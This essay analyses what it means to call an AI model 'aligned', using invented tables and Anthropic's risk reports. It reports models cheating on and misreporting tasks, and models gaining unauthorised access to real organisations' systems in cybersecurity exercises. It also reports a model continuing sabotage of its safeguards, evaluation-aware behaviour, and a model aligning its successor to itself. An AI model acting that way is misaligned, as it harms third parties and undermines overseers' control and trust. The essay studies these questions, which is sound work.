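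It is also unclear how many of these failures are misalignment. A model that cannot tell that its work is incomplete lacks an ability, and may still be trying to do what the user wants. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't separate the two. His best evidence that the models could tell is that, when he asked them directly, they typically answered at once that they had not finished. But he doesn't know whether that information affected what they wrote before he asked.

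Hubinger and Greenblatt are closer on other points than their wording suggests. Neither thinks current models secretly pursue goals of their own. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), both expect the real difficulty to come with systems smarter than the people overseeing them. Greenblatt sees about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, but he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. He cares about those tasks because safety research is full of them and he expects people to hand that research over to AI, so he, like Leike and Barak, is judging models for a particular job.

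One reader of Hubinger's essay asked whether pessimists could at least agree that current models are pretty well aligned. The reader suspected statements like "We have no idea how to align AI" either mean only that models are not perfectly aligned or conflict with everyday experience with them.

This is a fair reply to a critic who lists a few isolated failures, since Hubinger also admits that there are failures. It doesn't work against Greenblatt, whose everyday experience is of models that cheat on most tasks of a certain kind. Such models fall short of any plausible threshold for those tasks. The reader also leaves out a third possibility, that the pessimists are talking about future models. Someone can think, roughly as Hubinger does, that today's models are pretty well aligned but that nobody knows how to align much more capable ones.

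### Whether mostly aligned AI would be good enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everybody, but they do not hold the strictest view of "aligned". In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they think an imperfectly aligned AI could still produce excellent long-term results if its makers understood it well enough to build in some tolerance for error. They deny, however, that a "mostly aligned" AI would produce mostly okay results.

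These two claims are consistent. To see why, let a be an AI's degree of alignment and V(a) the value of the future it brings about, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures below are invented, because Yudkowsky and Soares give none.

| Degree of alignment, a | V(a) if value rises steadily | V(a) if value rises suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

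In the last column, an AI at 99 does as well as a perfect one, so alignment doesn't have to be perfect. But an AI at 95 does no better than one at 50. Someone who expects mostly good results from a mostly aligned AI is assuming results like those in the middle column.

Changing the standard for "aligned" makes no difference to this disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares would make the same forecast about the AI at 95 and only word it differently. They would say that an aligned AI could be catastrophic if everybody agreed to call an AI aligned at 90 or above, and that an AI can be very nearly aligned and still be catastrophic if the threshold were 99.

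The ambiguity of "mostly" causes some confusion here. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an AI that acts nice 95 per cent of the time, which is a share of occasions, not a degree of alignment. An AI might do this because its goals are almost right, or because it seldom has anything to gain by acting badly. These two kinds of AI would have the same record today but could behave very differently once they had more power. So besides asking how V depends on a, we have to ask how much we can infer about a from an AI's record.

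Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for pessimism concerns the second question. They argue that researchers can safely study only weak AIs, and that the first AIs powerful enough to do irreversible harm will differ from those in many important ways. They think even a mature science would struggle to prepare for all the differences. They compare the field today to alchemy, because developers grow AIs through training and do not understand what they have grown. They add that the argument doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow.

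The opposing view is that people will have many chances to correct their mistakes. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next.

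Equally well-aligned AIs can carry very different risks of disaster, depending on how often people can recover from the AIs' failures. Suppose ten generations of AI each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure. If people can never recover from one, the chance of disaster over the ten generations is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If they recover from 95 failures in 100, each generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, and the chance over all ten is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5 per cent.

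Hubinger replied to Garriga-Alonso that a model can do lasting damage without being able to seize power. Developers will probably use each model to help build the next, and a misaligned one could try to align its successor with itself instead of with people. The misalignment would then carry over into a more capable model, perhaps before anybody noticed it.

We can't yet tell from the evidence which of them is right. Developers have recovered from the failures of models they could oversee, but that is weak evidence about models they can't. Yudkowsky and Soares also lack direct evidence, because nobody has been able to test the systems they are reasoning about. Forecasts differ enormously. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent,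 even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Even if he and Yudkowsky used "aligned" in exactly the same way, their forecasts could still be almost as far apart.

### Rarer lapses and greater risk

When Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, it was making claims about two different quantities. Risk depends on how much harm lapses do as well as on how often they happen. Take two invented models, with harm in arbitrary units:

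| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a lapse | 2% | 0.5% |
| Lapses in 1,000 tasks | 20 | 5 |
| Harm done by each lapse | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm in 1,000 tasks | 20 | 50 |

Model B lapses a quarter as often as model A but does two and a half times as much expected harm. To do no more harm than A, it would have to lapse in at most 0.2 per cent of its tasks.

A more capable model can do more damage when it lapses, and Anthropic gave two other reasons why it can be riskier. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user would not think of, so a user who only glances at its work is less likely to notice a problem. And because it is useful, people give it more freedom and watch it less. They may also give it more work. If model B does three times as many tasks as model A, its total expected harm is seven and a half times as great.

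For a model to cause harm, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore assesses the two chances separately, treating the first as a matter of alignment and the second as one of monitoring and security. If monitoring stopped 70 per cent of model B's lapses before they did harm, and none of model A's, B's expected harm would fall from 50 to 15. B would then be less risky than A, though no better aligned than before. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

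Anthropic attributes the extra risk to the riskier model's abilities and the new uses they allow, and denies that alignment got worse. One could object that alignment should be measured by harm too, which would make model A the better aligned. Anthropic's view seems right but incomplete. A model doesn't become less aligned because someone gives it the password to a bank account, though its lapses may then do far more harm. But alignment should still depend on how bad the things are that a model tries to do, whether or not it succeeds. If one model's rare lapses are careless shortcuts and another's are attempts to ruin its user, the second is worse aligned even if a guard stops it every time.

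The best-aligned model need not be aligned, whichever scale we use. If a model counts as aligned only when it lapses in at most one task in 1,000, neither A nor B is aligned. So someone who replies to "This is our best-aligned model" with an example of the model misbehaving has not contradicted the claim.

People can still disagree about the ranking. Greenblatt points out that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and that this limit keeps moving. Suppose last year's model misreported 40 per cent of its ten-hour tasks, and this year's misreports 10 per cent of those but 40 per cent of the forty-hour tasks that people now give it. A test that uses the same tasks every year will show a large improvement, while someone who always gives models the hardest work they can manage will notice none. Based on what Anthropic had published, Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview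 behaved somewhat, but not hugely, better than earlier models. He also accepted that Anthropic might be right each time it reported an improvement, if its models had started from a low baseline.

The ranking also had exceptions. In one test, the conversation began with invented steps in which the model was already sabotaging its own safeguards, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Whether it was the best-aligned model overall therefore depends, at least in principle, on how much weight that result gets.

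Anthropic's later reports separate alignment from risk in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 5 above its earlier models on its automated audit. But by the start of September, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The estimate was still "low" when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the same rating for the company's November model.

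"Low" is a relative adjective, so a risk can be very low and still higher than before. Here a shared standard would resolve some of the disagreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Transformer quotes, says that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Someone with that standard could accept Anthropic's estimate of the danger and still deny that the danger is low. If both sides gave a probability, they would find out whether they disagreed about anything besides what counts as low.

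But a shared standard has limited use if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that used interpretability tools, which give researchers some view of a model's internal workings. In 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent.

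Suppose such an audit finds lapses in 1 per cent of transcripts. If the model never lapses when it acts on the belief that it is being tested, all the lapses come from the other 57 per cent of transcripts, and its rate there is about 1.75 per cent. But a model might also behave worse in tests, because it treats the consequences as unreal, and then its rate outside them would be below 1 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size of the effect or even its direction. Two people who apply the same standard to the same audit could reasonably disagree about whether the model passes.

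### When one misaligned act makes a model misaligned

The question about single lapses arises most clearly in the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

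In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September it retracted this and called the models' actions misaligned, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue.

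The verdict changed because of new facts, and the standard for a misaligned act seems to have stayed the same. Anthropic changed its opinion of the model for the same reason. In June it rated Mythos 5 only slightly behind Mythos Preview, using tests that did not include exercises of this kind. In September it described Mythos 5 as "unusually misaligned relative to more recent models".

That description compares Mythos 5 with other models and leaves open whether the others are misaligned too. Anthropic uses the word "misaligned" more readily for actions. It calls the actions in all four cases misaligned but within a narrow scope, because the models showed no sign of a goal beyond the exercise they were given and never tried to hide what they had done. In some cases, the models tried to stop.

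The noun "misalignment" allows more precision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, and claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic can therefore accept that its models have some misalignment without calling them misaligned. With "dirt" and "dirty" this would be very odd, since a table with some dirt on it is dirty. This contrast, like the remark "It did one misaligned thing, but it isn't a misaligned model", suggests that a whole model needs more than a minimal amount of misalignment to count as misaligned.

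How much more is hard to say, partly because the rate of misaligned acts depends heavily on which situations we count. The four cases involved seven test runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of fewer than two in 100 million. But that total includes a vast number of tasks that gave a model no occasion to do anything similar. In a simulated version of the most serious case, a situation that few users will ever create, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. With a threshold of one lapse in a million, Mythos 5 would look aligned by the transcript rate and badly misaligned by the simulation rate.

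If we treat a single act as evidence of what a model is disposed to do, we can ask whether the model would do the same again in similar circumstances, and whether good reasons to stop would stop it. By this test, the models in the four cases differ more than their actions do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was far less sensitive to evidence that it should stop.

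An unreleased research model usually continued its attack when researchers reran it from earlier points. It had seemed to behave best because, in the original run, it stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. A single act, good or bad, can therefore mislead people about how a model usually behaves.

Severity affects how much a single lapse proves. Suppose a hospital will accept a misread instruction once in 100 tasks but a deliberate deception only once in 100 million. After a million tasks, it finds one of each. The misread instruction is no cause for concern, since the standard allows about 10,000 of them in that many tasks. But if the model met the standard for deception, the chance of seeing even one would be only about 1 per cent. The hospital therefore has good reason to think that the model fails the standard, even though the standard allows some deceptions. Similarly,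 a person who says "It deceived someone, so it isn't aligned" may be applying a threshold, and need not believe that "aligned" means "never lapses".

A model that lapses often enough fails both the strict and the lenient standard. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a similar cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. The word "reliably" suggests the lenient standard, which sets a threshold, since a reliable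 car may have broken down once. But a car that broke down on nine of 43 trips would not be reliable, so Mythos 5 fails both standards in this setting.

A defender of the model could still argue that these were not lapses, because it believed the people it was dealing with were simulated. This is a dispute about which acts count, like the dispute about whether light bulbs count as things in an empty warehouse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to reject this defence in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when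 a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

More experiments may not settle what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A company can decide whether to let the model into its network without answering that question. If a model treats harmful actions as acceptable whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and cannot reliably tell when they are, the company is in danger even if the model sincerely believes it is in a simulation each time it causes harm.
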